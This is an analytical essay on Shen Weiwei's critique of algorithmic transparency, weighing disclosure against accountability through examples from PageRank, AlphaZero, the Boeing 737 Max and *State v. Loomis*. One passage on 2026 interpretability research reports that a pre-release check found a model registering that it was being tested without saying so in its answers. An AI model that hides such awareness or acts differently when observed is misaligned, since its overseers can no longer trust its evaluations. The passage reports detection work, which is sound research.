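# Shen Weiwei's "The Myth of the Principle of Algorithmic Transparency"

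## What the article claims and what it means by transparency

Algorithmic transparency is the principle that those who design or use an algorithm should let other people see how it works. "Algorithm" here loosely means a computer program that makes or shapes decisions about people, such as one that scores loan applicants, ranks search results or picks out air passengers for a closer search. Critics call such a program a black box when outsiders can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. Transparency is meant to reveal that process, and by the late 2010s many lawyers in both China and the United States saw it as the natural starting point for regulation.

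In *The Myth of the Principle of Algorithmic Transparency* (算法透明原则的迷思), Shen Weiwei (沈伟伟) argues that a general duty of disclosure is usually neither feasible nor necessary, and that the law should focus mainly on holding people accountable for what their algorithms do. The article appeared in the sixth issue of the Chinese journal Global Law Review (环球法律评论) in 2019.

Shen was then an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law. The University of Oxford's profile *Weiwei Shen* lists a master's degree from the Oxford Internet Institute and a doctorate in law from the University of Pennsylvania, with a thesis on the regulation of online infringement. Two works that Shen co-translated are better clues to where the argument comes from. With Li Xu, Shen translated *Code 2.0*, in which the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argues that software can constrain behaviour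 much as law does. With Xue Di, Shen translated *Accountable Algorithms*, an American law review article by the computer scientists and lawyers Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016). Shen's article owes much to this second work. Three examples from its introduction reappear there: the airport screening rule that terrorists could game, the source code that laypeople cannot read, and the traveller who wonders whether the published rule really picked them out.

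Shen's immediate opponents, though, are Chinese. In a footnote Shen names four articles from 2018 and 2019, by Zhang Endian, Gao Xueqiang, Liu Youhua and Zhang Shuling, on subjects from the right to an explanation to algorithms in the news media. According to Shen, such writers had made transparency the first principle of algorithm regulation before anyone in China had examined it closely. Some of them argued that once an algorithm is transparent, people can know how it works, and that once they know how it works, they can solve the problems it causes. Shen proposes to pour "a ladle of cold water" on this optimism, and spends much of the article trying to refute one or the other of these two steps.

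Chinese opinion was less uniform than this suggests. In *Legal Regulation of the Black Box of AI Algorithms* (人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制), Xu Feng (2019), writing at Shen's university in the same year, collected eleven arguments for transparency, seven against it, and a middle position. Xu concluded that non-disclosure should be the rule and disclosure the exception. Shen was therefore attacking a visible group of writers, but the stronger claim that transparency had become the basic principle of both Chinese practice and scholarship goes too far.

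### The case for openness

Before criticising the principle, Shen sets out the case for it. Liberal thinkers since Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill have valued open government because it makes officials answerable and protects the citizen's right to know. Chinese administrative law has its own forms of open government, including public hearings and the publication of government information. Shen calls algorithmic transparency an extension of this tradition rather than simply an instance of it, because private companies build and use most algorithms.

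Both benefits also apply to algorithms. If an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, people can cite the disclosed rules when they claim that its operator is responsible. Shen adds that transparency works better for algorithms than for human decisions in one respect, because people can look for hidden bias in the "brain" of an algorithm but not in an official's head. (Kroll and colleagues use the same image, but to recommend technical verification over disclosure.) The right to know lets outside experts monitor algorithms and gives people affected by an algorithm's decision some grounds for contesting it.

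Shen traces the wider debate over algorithmic transparency to American elections. After the disputed presidential vote of 2000, which ended in the Supreme Court case *Bush v. Gore*, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002 and promoted electronic voting machines. Technology companies rushed into the market, but voters could not tell when a machine sent its data to the counting centre, whether the centre recorded each vote correctly, or whether someone had falsified or hacked the totals. Publishing the machines' algorithms looked like a good remedy. Until then, Shen writes, the discussion had mostly stayed inside the software industry, among supporters of open-source software, whose code anyone may read.

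Shen later returns to voting machines as the clearest case in which disclosure is feasible. Shen sees no serious threat to national security, social order or private rights. Publication might help a hacker break in, but technical safeguards and supervision can contain that risk. Voters also can't exploit what they learn, because knowing how a machine counts doesn't give them more than one vote. By contrast, an exam candidate who knows how a grading program scores essays can tailor an essay to its criteria.

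Shen says little here about the manufacturers. A 2004 article by Andrew Massey, which Shen cites in a footnote, has the voting companies' "proprietary code" in its title, so a conflict with private rights evidently did exist. A better explanation of why disclosure seems acceptable here may be that the public interest in an honest count outweighs a company's trade secret. One could weigh those interests for other algorithms too. Shen also concedes only that disclosure is feasible, not that published code would settle the voters' worries, most of which concern what happens to the machines and the totals on election day.

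### A narrow definition

Scholars use "algorithmic transparency" in different ways, and Shen looks for what they agree on. Shen arrives at a principle of regulation in advance, which requires those who design or use an algorithm to disclose its elements, including source code, input data and outputs. Shen uses "transparency", "openness" and "disclosure" interchangeably, and applies the principle to both government and private business. Shen also treats the principle as a general and compulsory legal rule, so even a few important exceptions count against it.

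Shen's definition deliberately excludes the broader concept used by Frank Pasquale, the American law professor whose book *The Black Box Society* (2015) did much to make the problem famous. In Shen's reading, Pasquale treats transparency as the combined result of published code, analysis of the algorithm and audits. Shen grants that this gives Pasquale's theory more explanatory power and that Pasquale sees the limits of disclosure clearly. But Shen objects that such a broad concept blurs the line between transparency and other regulatory tools, which could cause trouble in theory and in practice.

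This narrow definition is a reasonable choice of method, because if "transparency" covered every means of finding out what an algorithm does, nobody could ask whether it works better than the alternatives. But the definition also leads Shen to count some measures as evidence for the rival approach that others would call transparency. Shen later discusses the principles for algorithms issued in 2017 by the Association for Computing Machinery, an American professional body, and classes their provisions on audits, testing and explanation as regulation after the fact. A follower of Pasquale could accept most of Shen's practical conclusions and describe them as a defence of transparency.

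It is also unclear who still held the narrow view. Xu argued that people who call for transparency want a short description of an algorithm that covers its assumptions and limits, its logic, its functions, its risks, who designed it and when it has changed in important ways. Xu thought source code was the wrong thing to publish because it is complex, changes constantly and means nothing to most customers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Transparency's AI Problem* describes a similar move away from disclosing code and data in the American debate about government algorithms. Shen's criticism therefore applies most strongly to a duty to publish a system's technical details. The definition barely covers a duty to publish a plain account of what the system is for and where it fails.

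### How strong the thesis is

Shen argues that in the age of large-scale regulation of algorithms, the principle of transparency is "usually" neither feasible nor necessary, and that its proper place is "non-universal" and "subsidiary". In the conclusion, Shen says the article is not meant to deny that transparency has a role. Shen compares transparency to Dr Watson, whose work on the facts may help Sherlock Holmes with a simple case but is not useful in every case. Holmes stands for regulation after the fact, above all accountability.

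Shen uses "not feasible" to mean that disclosure conflicts with national security, social order or private rights. "Not necessary" is meant to cover the remaining cases, where the law could compel disclosure but, Shen argues, this would achieve little.

The weak word in this claim is "usually". It makes the claim one about frequency, and Shen supports it with a series of examples that are well chosen but, because they were selected, are weak evidence of frequency. The article also gives no test for identifying the exceptions, beyond remarking that disclosure remains feasible where the conflict stays within reasonable limits. Xu at least tried to draw a line, proposing that the public should be able to demand disclosure of algorithms with a monopoly position and of those the state pays for to provide general public services.

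Shen's claim is about whether algorithmic transparency deserves its place as a general legal principle, and the first charge against it is that it is infeasible. The phrase "neither necessary nor sufficient" is a poor summary of this claim because it leaves out infeasibility and was probably taken from a claim about proof. Kroll and colleagues write in their abstract that disclosure of source code is "often neither necessary" nor "sufficient" to demonstrate that a process is fair. They explain that it is unnecessary because computer science offers other techniques, and insufficient because code is hard to analyse.

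Still, the summary captures something that Shen's own wording obscures. Under the heading of necessity, Shen mostly argues that people may not understand what is disclosed and that harm may follow anyway. These are reasons to think disclosure is insufficient, but they don't show that it is unnecessary, because something can be insufficient on its own and still be indispensable, like one of two keys to a safe. To show that regulators can do without disclosure, Shen needs another tool that does the same job without it. The last part of the article proposes one, claiming that accountability can largely cover whatever transparency achieves. Shen's case that disclosure is unnecessary therefore depends much more on that later claim than on the section about necessity.

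### Before and after, essence and use

The argument depends on two contrasts, one of which is about timing. Ex ante regulation tries to prevent harm before it occurs, while ex post regulation responds to harm afterwards through liability, remedies or audit. Shen classes transparency as ex ante and accountability as ex post.

The other contrast is about what the law focuses on, and Shen draws it from an American exchange about robots. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), Ryan Calo argued that lawyers should identify the "essential qualities" of a new technology, meaning the characteristics that distinguish it from earlier ones. Robots can do physical harm as well as pass data around, they behave in ways nobody anticipated, and people respond to them as social beings. Calo thought that people who understand such qualities from the start are more likely to make sensible law.

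Jack Balkin admired the analysis but rejected its starting point. In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), he objected that a technology's features depend on how people use it, and that uses change. Thirty years earlier, the ability to make calls away from home might have seemed essential to a mobile phone, but that is no longer what people mainly use one for. Balkin's title echoes an 1897 lecture by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who taught lawyers to look at law's social function and practical use. Balkin wanted them to look at technology in the same way and ask which problems and power relations it makes prominent.

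Shen calls Calo's approach essentialism and Balkin's pragmatism, and links them to the contrast in time between transparency and accountability. For transparency, the regulator has to find out what an algorithm is, while for accountability the regulator has to find out what it does in practice and how it changes relations between people. Shen argues that lawyers faced with a discriminatory algorithm should study how the discrimination comes about and leave writing the source code to engineers.

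This account of the exchange is a little too neat. Calo was interested in essential qualities because of their effects on society, and he praised "interdisciplinary pragmatism" as perhaps the greatest legacy of internet law. As Shen acknowledges, Balkin counted Calo, along with all American lawyers, among the heirs of Holmes. More importantly, neither was arguing about disclosure, and Balkin drew no contrast between regulation before and after harm. In his essay, Balkin also points out a problem for Shen's side. When a self-learning system built by many people injures someone, it may be very hard to say who is responsible, because intent is usually absent and the particular injury is hard to foresee. Liability without fault, meanwhile, may stifle innovation.

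The two contrasts are also distinct in practice, since a rule can apply in advance and still address use and effects. Xu describes a scheme that South Korea's financial regulator introduced in 2016 for robo-advisers, programs that recommend investments. A three-stage review tested how stable the algorithms were, what returns they produced and whether the system as a whole was secure. Xu wanted only programs that pass such tests to reach the market. This is ex ante regulation, but it depends little on a theory of what the software essentially is.

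One of Shen's own examples shows the opposite combination, a demand for technical detail after the harm. A missile goes astray in a test and kills people, and the public demands the guidance algorithm. The benefits Shen grants to transparency have the same mixed timing, since people would use the disclosed rules afterwards to make claims and bring challenges. Kroll and colleagues' whole proposal connects advance measures to later review, since they want designers to use technical tools beforehand so that reviewers have evidence to examine.

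Shen claims only that the two contrasts reflect each other "to some degree", and adds that accountability can itself push companies to improve their technology. That hedge makes the pairing mostly harmless, but the pairing still proves less than the article needs. Balkin's argument counts against rules that focus on source code for its own sake. It gives no reason to prefer liability to a good test before release, so Shen has to justify that preference by comparing costs.

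## Whether algorithms can be disclosed, and understood once disclosed

A general duty to publish source code, input data and outputs would conflict with interests the law already protects. Shen groups these conflicts under national security, social order and private rights, and considers national security the hardest to overcome. In the example of the missile test that goes wrong, Shen grants that the public's demand for disclosure may be entirely fair, but the armed forces can hardly publish the guidance algorithm without revealing it to their enemies. Secrecy laws are also an obstacle, including Article 53 of the Chinese constitution, which obliges citizens to keep state secrets.

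Under social order, Shen worries mostly about people exploiting published rules. Gamblers who know how a lottery program draws its winners could enter when they are most likely to win, and candidates could tailor their writing to score well on an automated language test. The main example is Google's PageRank, an early method of ranking search results, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin described publicly in 1998. PageRank treats a link as a vote. Each page divides its score among the pages it links to, and a page's score is roughly the sum of the shares it receives. Anyone who knows this can set up hundreds of worthless pages that all link to the one they want to promote. According to Shen, content farms (companies that mass-produce articles to attract search traffic), phishing sites and others pushed their way up the results, and Google protected the quality of its results by disclosing less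 and less and secretly changing what it had already published.

The example is a good one, but disclosure wasn't the only cause. Shen mentions in a footnote that Google, unlike some smaller search engines, refused to keep a blacklist for its English-language search, which gave content farms more room to operate. Secrecy didn't stop the gaming either, since people can learn a good deal about an algorithm by changing a page and watching where it ranks. The danger of disclosure also depends on what an algorithm measures. Links are a stand-in for quality that people can fake. A lender's rule that rewards paying bills on time is less dangerous to disclose, because the obvious way to satisfy it is to pay them on time.

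Private rights come up most often in lending, credit scoring and medicine, where statutes and contracts impose duties of confidentiality. Shen points out that financial companies have resisted disclosure by invoking patents, copyright, trade secrets and even trade marks. Only trade secrets among these depend on secrecy. A patent office publishes an invention in exchange for protecting it, and PageRank was patented. Personal privacy is a weaker objection to publishing code than to publishing data, because a bank can usually describe its scoring formula without releasing its customers' records.

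### Exceptions and principles

Shen concludes from these conflicts that disclosure is not generally feasible enough to be a basic legal principle. Lawyers rarely hold other principles to that standard. Court hearings are normally public, for example, but courts close those that involve state secrets or children. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished rules, which either apply or don't, from principles, which have weight and can be outweighed in one case without ceasing to be principles.

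China's regulations on open government information, revised in 2019, are an even closer parallel. They make openness the norm and secrecy the exception, with exceptions for state secrets, threats to public security and social stability, trade secrets and personal privacy. Shen's own list is nearly the same. Shen accepts open government as a principle of Chinese public law, so the same conflicts can't by themselves rule out openness as a principle for algorithms.

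A better defense of the conclusion is that if almost every commercial algorithm is a trade secret, the exceptions cover most cases, and it is misleading to call disclosure the norm. This argument depends far more on trade secrets than on the missile example.

But limited disclosure helps most with trade secrets. A company can show its algorithm to a regulator or a court under a duty of confidence without showing it to competitors. The Association for Computing Machinery similarly suggested that access to training data could be limited to qualified and authorised people. Shen answers that restricting the audience eases the tension but can't resolve every conflict.

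That is true, though it concedes a lot. An inspector who keeps a language test's marking method secret doesn't help cheats. Some risk of leaks remains, and for a few military systems even a small audience may be too large. The greater drawback is that the public have to trust the inspector. Limited disclosure therefore preserves much of transparency's value for accountability, but rather little of its value for the right to know.

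The main reply to Shen in Chinese, An Jincheng's *On the Levels of Algorithmic Transparency* (算法透明层次论, 2023), makes a concession on source code. An thinks the state shouldn't force companies to publish it, because publication affects copyright and trade secrets and may invite manipulation. Companies should instead either publish it or explain why they won't. An also reports that New York City tried in 2017 to make agencies publish the code of systems they used to impose penalties, but dropped the idea after strong opposition.

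Some companies voluntarily disclose information about their algorithms. The delivery company Meituan has released the code of some of its algorithms, and ByteDance had an engineer publicly explain how its news app Toutiao recommends articles. A general account like ByteDance's helps manipulators much less than a complete formula does. So whether disclosure is feasible depends on how much detail the law requires and who receives it. Shen's argument is strongest against full public disclosure.

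### Four barriers to understanding

Shen argues that even where the law can compel disclosure, people may not understand the algorithm any better afterwards. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) had already criticised the assumption that people who can see a system can also know how it works and govern it. Shen names four obstacles to understanding a disclosed algorithm: the audience's limited skills, the complexity of algorithms, machine learning and obfuscating disclosure.

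Most judges, jurors, officials and ordinary citizens can't read code. Experts can read it for them, but Shen notes that this costs money and introduces errors. Medical records and company accounts have the same problem, yet people still see a point in disclosing them. An agrees that publishing code does little to help ordinary people understand it, but adds that specialists can find discrimination and defects in it.

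Complexity is harder to deal with, because it prevents experts too from understanding an algorithm. Shen says that even simple algorithms can be unknowable, and cites Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, as proof that a certain class of algorithms is unknowable. This misreads the theorem, which concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. Rice proved that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none does.

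The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone had a perfect detector for the property "refuses at least one applicant over 60". To find out whether a program M stops on input x, they could write a new program that runs M on x, ignores the result, and then refuses every applicant. This new program refuses applicants over 60 if M stops, but never refuses anyone if M runs forever. Checking it with the detector would therefore show whether M stops on x, for any M and x, which Turing proved impossible.

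The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out understanding a particular program. Anyone who reads a ten-line program that refuses everyone with an income below 5,000 yuan can see that it will refuse some people over 60. If a program always stops and accepts only a finite number of inputs, one could in principle try them all, although this may take far too long. A regulator can't have a perfect automatic checker for all software, but can use one that sometimes returns "don't know", or require developers to write programs that a checker can handle.

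Shen's practical point about complexity is sounder. Engineers make a large system understandable by dividing it into modules, explaining each one and combining the explanations. But modules can interact in ways nobody predicted, especially when they rely on outside cloud services. Shen adds that the method works well only if the designers planned for it from the start. That is a reason to impose some duties in advance, which is in tension with the article's preference for regulation after the fact.

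In machine learning, a program derives its decision rule from data instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Shen objects that because such a program keeps learning, whatever its owner discloses is out of date a moment later. Studying the fixed code is like marking the side of a moving boat to show where a sword fell overboard, as a man does in a Chinese proverb. Shen makes an exception only for a very few strictly controlled cases of supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer.

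This confuses learning with use. Developers commonly train a model, fix its parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output), put it into service, and replace it weeks or months later. Between updates, the same input produces the same output, or the same range of outputs if the system includes some randomness. Large language models normally work this way too. A conversation changes the text the model receives, but not its parameters. Supervised learning is also a standard method for credit scoring and many other decisions about people, so the exception is much larger than Shen allows.

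Shen's own examples don't quite fit the claim either. One is an advertising system that chooses what to show you based on whether you clicked on the last advertisement. A fixed rule could do that, because the click is a new input. Another is the Spamhaus blacklist of addresses that send junk email, which changes constantly but which one can still consult at any moment. Some recommendation systems do update their parameters continuously, but an operator can save dated copies and record which version produced each decision.

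Shen also argues that machine learning models, even ones that never change, pick up statistical relationships in their data, which are very different from the kind of cause or reason sought in law. A lender could disclose exactly how much weight its model gives an applicant's postcode without giving a good reason for counting it.

Obfuscating disclosure means releasing so much irrelevant material that nobody can find what matters. Shen compares it to a company handing investigators tens of thousands of documents to obstruct a review of its accounts. The tactic is real, but rules can limit it by specifying what a company must disclose and in what form. The comparison also weakens the article's larger argument, because Shen classes audits as a tool of regulation after the fact, and an auditor or court investigating harm will face the same excess of documents.

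### Explaining decisions

An disputes that black boxes are as common or as opaque as sceptics suppose. An is responding to another Chinese legal scholar, Chen Jinghui, but the reply applies equally to Shen's claims about machine learning. Many models are transparent by design. Linear regression, which predicts a quantity by adding up weighted factors, uses a method that Chinese pupils learn in secondary school. A small decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow by hand. An says such models are used far more widely than black boxes. That is plausible for ordinary business software, but An gives no figures, and the systems people worry about most may be black boxes.

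An separates three ways a model can be transparent. People may be able to follow its overall logic, account for each of its parts, or work through the whole calculation themselves. A model can be transparent in one way but not another. K-means clustering, which sorts data into groups, has a simple logic but starts from randomly chosen points, so nobody can account for that part. Combining many decision trees improves the predictions but soon makes the model too large for a person to work through.

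For models that fail these tests, researchers have developed explainable AI, techniques for making a model's workings or individual decisions understandable. One technique fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour in cases similar to the one being explained. For systems that keep learning from their environment, An mentions methods that imitate the system's behaviour or infer a goal that would explain it. These explanations are approximations, so they can be wrong even when they are easy to understand.

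Counterfactual explanations avoid some of this difficulty. They tell a person what would have had to be different for the decision to change. An's example is a refused credit card, and a loan works in the same way. Suppose a bank calculates a score as follows and lends to anyone who reaches 20:

score = 4 × monthly income − 10 × missed payments − 0.5 × existing debt

Income and debt are in thousands of yuan. An applicant earns 12,000 yuan a month, has missed one payment and owes 40,000 yuan. The score is 48 − 10 − 20 = 18, so the bank refuses the loan. If the debt were 36,000 yuan, the score would be 48 − 10 − 18 = 20, and the bank would lend. The bank can therefore tell the applicant, "We would have approved this loan if you had owed 4,000 yuan less."

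The applicant doesn't need to see the formula or know any mathematics. The bank doesn't need to understand the formula either, because it can change the inputs slightly and see when the answer changes. The method works just as well if the formula is a neural network with millions of parameters.

But the bank can choose which explanation to give, since an income of 12,500 yuan would also have brought the score up to 20, and so would a clean payment record. It might choose the missed payment, which the applicant can no longer do anything about. A single counterfactual also can't show whether the bank turns down women more often than men with similar finances, because that requires comparing many decisions.

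Counterfactuals weaken Shen's suggestion that most machine learning results can't be explained. But they also support Shen's passing remark that disclosure is only one route to understanding, since the applicant learns something useful while the code stays secret. An counts this as transparency, though it mostly falls outside Shen's narrow definition.

### AlphaGo's moves

One of Shen's examples of a system that people can't understand is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champions Lee Sedol and Ke Jie. Its engineers were amateur players. According to Shen, they couldn't have explained every move, because if they had understood the moves, they might have been world champions themselves.

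The inference is too quick, because understanding a good move is easier than finding one. Many people can follow a mathematical proof they could never have come up with, and chess coaches explain the games of players who would beat them. Later work on AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, provides more direct evidence. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked inside the network and found many close matches to human chess concepts, although the program had never seen a human game.

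Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went after concepts that humans didn't already have. A neural network represents each chess position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a direction v in the space of these lists. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines from its search, and looked for the simplest v that satisfied

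v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the internal numbers along the better and the worse line. In other words, the concept had to be at least as present in the better line throughout. They then kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero lacked but could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Of the rest, they removed another 27.1% that human games could account for just as well.

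Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Results got better for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

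In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly wasteful detour has a good explanation. The pawn's advance exposed the black king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

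Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four participants, and the lesson may just have encouraged them to look for stranger moves. The grandmasters also learned from examples, because the method doesn't describe the concept in words, whereas a judge would want reasons that someone can state. Still, the results count against treating superhuman performance as a sign that people can't understand a system. Shen was probably right that AlphaGo's engineers couldn't explain every move, but they were limited by the tools and effort available to them.

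### Large models in 2026

Large language models are a more serious test, because they are much bigger than AlphaZero and their tasks have no score to check against. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic have moved away from their long-standing goal of fully explaining a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult. They now favour work that can improve safety within about 18 months. A Google DeepMind team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025).

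Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the words must carry much of the information. When Anthropic used the method to check its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but its answers didn't mention this. However, the training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions. Lindsey reports that such tools already support Anthropic's monitoring but aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

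Cammarata is less cautious about mechanisms, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks are hopelessly tangled. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of the units examined in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, and that only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. This is a working hypothesis based on preliminary checks. Even if it is right, knowing what each unit does wouldn't by itself explain why the model gave a particular answer, just as a list of every employee's duties doesn't explain a company's decision.

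Shen's distinction between disclosure and understanding has held up well for the largest models, and better than some of the arguments for it. Qwen3-32B is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. Its developer has disclosed far more than most transparency laws would demand, and specialists are still working out what the parameters mean. But Cammarata could study the model from outside the company only because its parameters were public.

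## Whether disclosure prevents harm, and the case for accountability afterwards

Shen argues that an algorithm may still do harm even if the law can compel disclosure and experts can understand what they receive. Its flaws can go unnoticed, it can react badly to its surroundings, and people can interfere with its use, so that nobody can be sure it applied the published rule. Shen illustrates these dangers with a security bug, two plane crashes and a criminal sentence.

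### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a free program that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. A computer connected to such a site could check that the connection was still alive by sending a short message and its length, and the server would send the same text back. But the server didn't check the length, so an attacker could send one letter, claim it was 64,000 letters long, and receive that letter followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords.

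The Heartbleed bug survived in OpenSSL for two years, until April 2014, even though anyone could read the code. It is a counterexample to a maxim popular with supporters of open-source software, which Shen cites in a footnote, that no bug can hide if enough people look at the code. Kroll and colleagues add that even the best commercial tools for finding this type of error missed Heartbleed, because its structure differed slightly from the patterns the tools searched for.

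The way the bug was found partly supports disclosure. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it while improving their own security-testing tools, but Neel Mehta of Google found it independently by reading OpenSSL's code line by line, which an outsider could do only because the code was public. Disclosure worked slowly here, largely because few people had a reason to do such tedious work.

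Accountability afterwards would hardly have worked better. OpenSSL's developers gave the program away under a licence that disclaims liability, and an attack normally left no trace in a server's records, so few victims could have proved they were attacked. A more promising remedy is to prevent the mistake when the program is written. Kroll and colleagues point out that some programming languages make it impossible, though developers often avoid them for the sake of speed.

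### The Boeing 737 Max

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from a sensor on the aircraft's nose caused a control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Shen argues that engineers can't predict exactly how a program will interact with weather and other outside conditions, and takes the crashes as proof that transparency can't prevent such failures.

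A broken sensor isn't very surprising, though. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. Boeing later changed the system to compare them. An independent engineer who knew about the original design could have objected to it before the aircraft carried passengers.

An draws the opposite conclusion from the same crashes. The pilots' manual didn't mention MCAS, and pilots can't work well with a system they don't know exists. In a 2021 agreement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the aviation regulator about MCAS, which helped keep the system out of the manuals.

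An's argument fits the first crash better than the second. After the first, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots how to cut power to the motor it used. In the second crash, the Ethiopian pilots cut the power but couldn't move the controls enough by hand, and eventually switched the motor back on. So keeping MCAS secret was dangerous, but telling pilots about it didn't make a bad design safe. Moreover, the pilots needed a plain account of what the system did, which mostly falls outside Shen's narrow definition of transparency.

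### *State v. Loomis*

Shen's third example is Eric Loomis. A Wisconsin court sentenced him after consulting COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. COMPAS had rated him a high risk. According to Shen, Loomis argued that however transparent the program was, he would still question whether it had applied its disclosed rules to him.

Loomis argued that he couldn't check whether his score was accurate because the program's developer treated its formula as a trade secret and wouldn't reveal how it weighted different factors. He also objected that the score relied on group statistics and took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016, but it required courts to receive a written warning about the program's limits, including the secrecy of its formula. Shen mentions the case earlier in the article as an example of a company using trade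 secrecy to resist disclosure. The case can't also show that disclosure fails, because the developer never disclosed the formula.

Shen's other example, the electronic breathalyser, is better. Publishing its code wouldn't reveal a worn-out probe, or an officer who takes bribes or treats some drivers differently because of their race.

These cases show only that disclosure isn't enough to prevent harm. Shen's argument that the law can do without disclosure also relies on the claim that accountability can do most of what disclosure does.

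### What the file-sharing cases depended on

The article's model for accountability is the American response to file-sharing software, which let people copy files directly from each other's computers. Users mostly copied music and films without paying, and copyright owners sued the companies behind the programs for contributing to the infringement. According to Shen, courts at first cared whether a program relied on a central server, which knowledge of the algorithm could settle. By the *Grokster* case of 2005, Shen says, they cared only whether the program's consequences amounted to contributory infringement.

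The technical distinction did lose much of its importance. Napster kept a central index of the songs its users offered, so it could find and block infringing files, and in 2001 a federal appeals court held that it was probably liable. Aimster encrypted its users' traffic and said it couldn't know what they were copying. Another appeals court held in 2003 that deliberately avoiding knowledge counts as knowledge. Grokster and its co-defendant StreamCast had no central index, and the lower courts ruled in their favour largely for that reason, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the decision.

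But the Supreme Court based liability on intent rather than consequences, holding that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement. It left in place an earlier rule, from a 1984 case about video recorders, that a company isn't liable merely because it sells a product with substantial lawful uses and knows that some buyers will misuse it. The evidence of the two companies' intent included internal messages and advertising plans, which showed that both were trying to attract former Napster users. Neither had tried to develop a filter for copyrighted files. Both earned money from advertisements, so more copying meant more revenue. The court added that the lack of a filter wouldn't have been enough on its own to make them liable.

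Shen is therefore right that the copyright owners didn't need to win an argument about source code. But they needed the companies' internal documents, which they could get because American courts make each side in a lawsuit hand over relevant papers. That is also a form of disclosure, although it comes after the harm and reaches a limited audience.

The harm was also unusually easy to detect, because a record company could log on and search for its own songs. A rejected loan applicant can't easily detect discrimination, and if the lender's model discriminates without anyone intending it, there will be no internal messages showing a plan.

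American scholars have proposed ways around the problem of intent. Lucero (2020), in *US Algorithm Governance Policy and Approaches to Implementation* (美国算法治理政策与实施进路), describes David Vladeck's proposal to make liability for self-driving cars strict, so that victims wouldn't have to prove fault. They would still have to show that the car caused their injury. An thinks transparency helps most with liability when it comes to proving causation, because it can supply the missing evidence. An adds that demanding legal requirements often defeat such claims. For instance, it would have been hard to make a legal case against Meituan after news reports that its delivery-time algorithm was putting riders under dangerous pressure.

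Shen also acknowledges that the law alone didn't defeat music piracy. Streaming services made legal copies so cheap and convenient that fewer people bothered with illegal ones.

### The argument from cost

Shen's more general argument for accountability is that it costs less than transparency. Citing *Foundations of Economic Analysis of Law* (2004) by the American economist Steven Shavell, Shen writes that the law tends to prefer regulation in advance when preventing harm costs less than the harm itself. Making machine learning transparent is expensive and may not work, whereas after an accident it is usually clearer who did what and what followed, and a court can assign responsibility without mastering every technical detail. Shen doesn't calculate these costs in detail.

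This test doesn't distinguish between the two approaches, because liability can also prevent harm. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. If a precaution costs less than the harm it prevents, the company should take it, whether the pressure comes from a regulator or the threat of a lawsuit. The two approaches should be compared by which kind of pressure works better.

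Shavell compared liability with regulation in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. Liability has an advantage when companies know more about their risks than regulators do. It is also usually cheaper to run, because courts only have to act when something goes wrong. But it works badly when companies can't afford to pay for all the harm they may cause, or when they are likely to escape a lawsuit. They may escape because the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears only years later, or can't be traced to its source. Shavell concluded that the best policy often combines liability with regulation.

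Software companies usually know their products better than regulators do, which supports Shen. But many harms from algorithms are hard to trace.

Suppose an algorithm has a 1% chance each year of causing 100 million yuan of harm. The expected harm is 1 million yuan a year. Testing costs 0.5 million a year and cuts the chance to 0.2%, which reduces the expected harm to 0.2 million. Testing therefore prevents 0.8 million of expected harm a year, for a net gain of 0.3 million.

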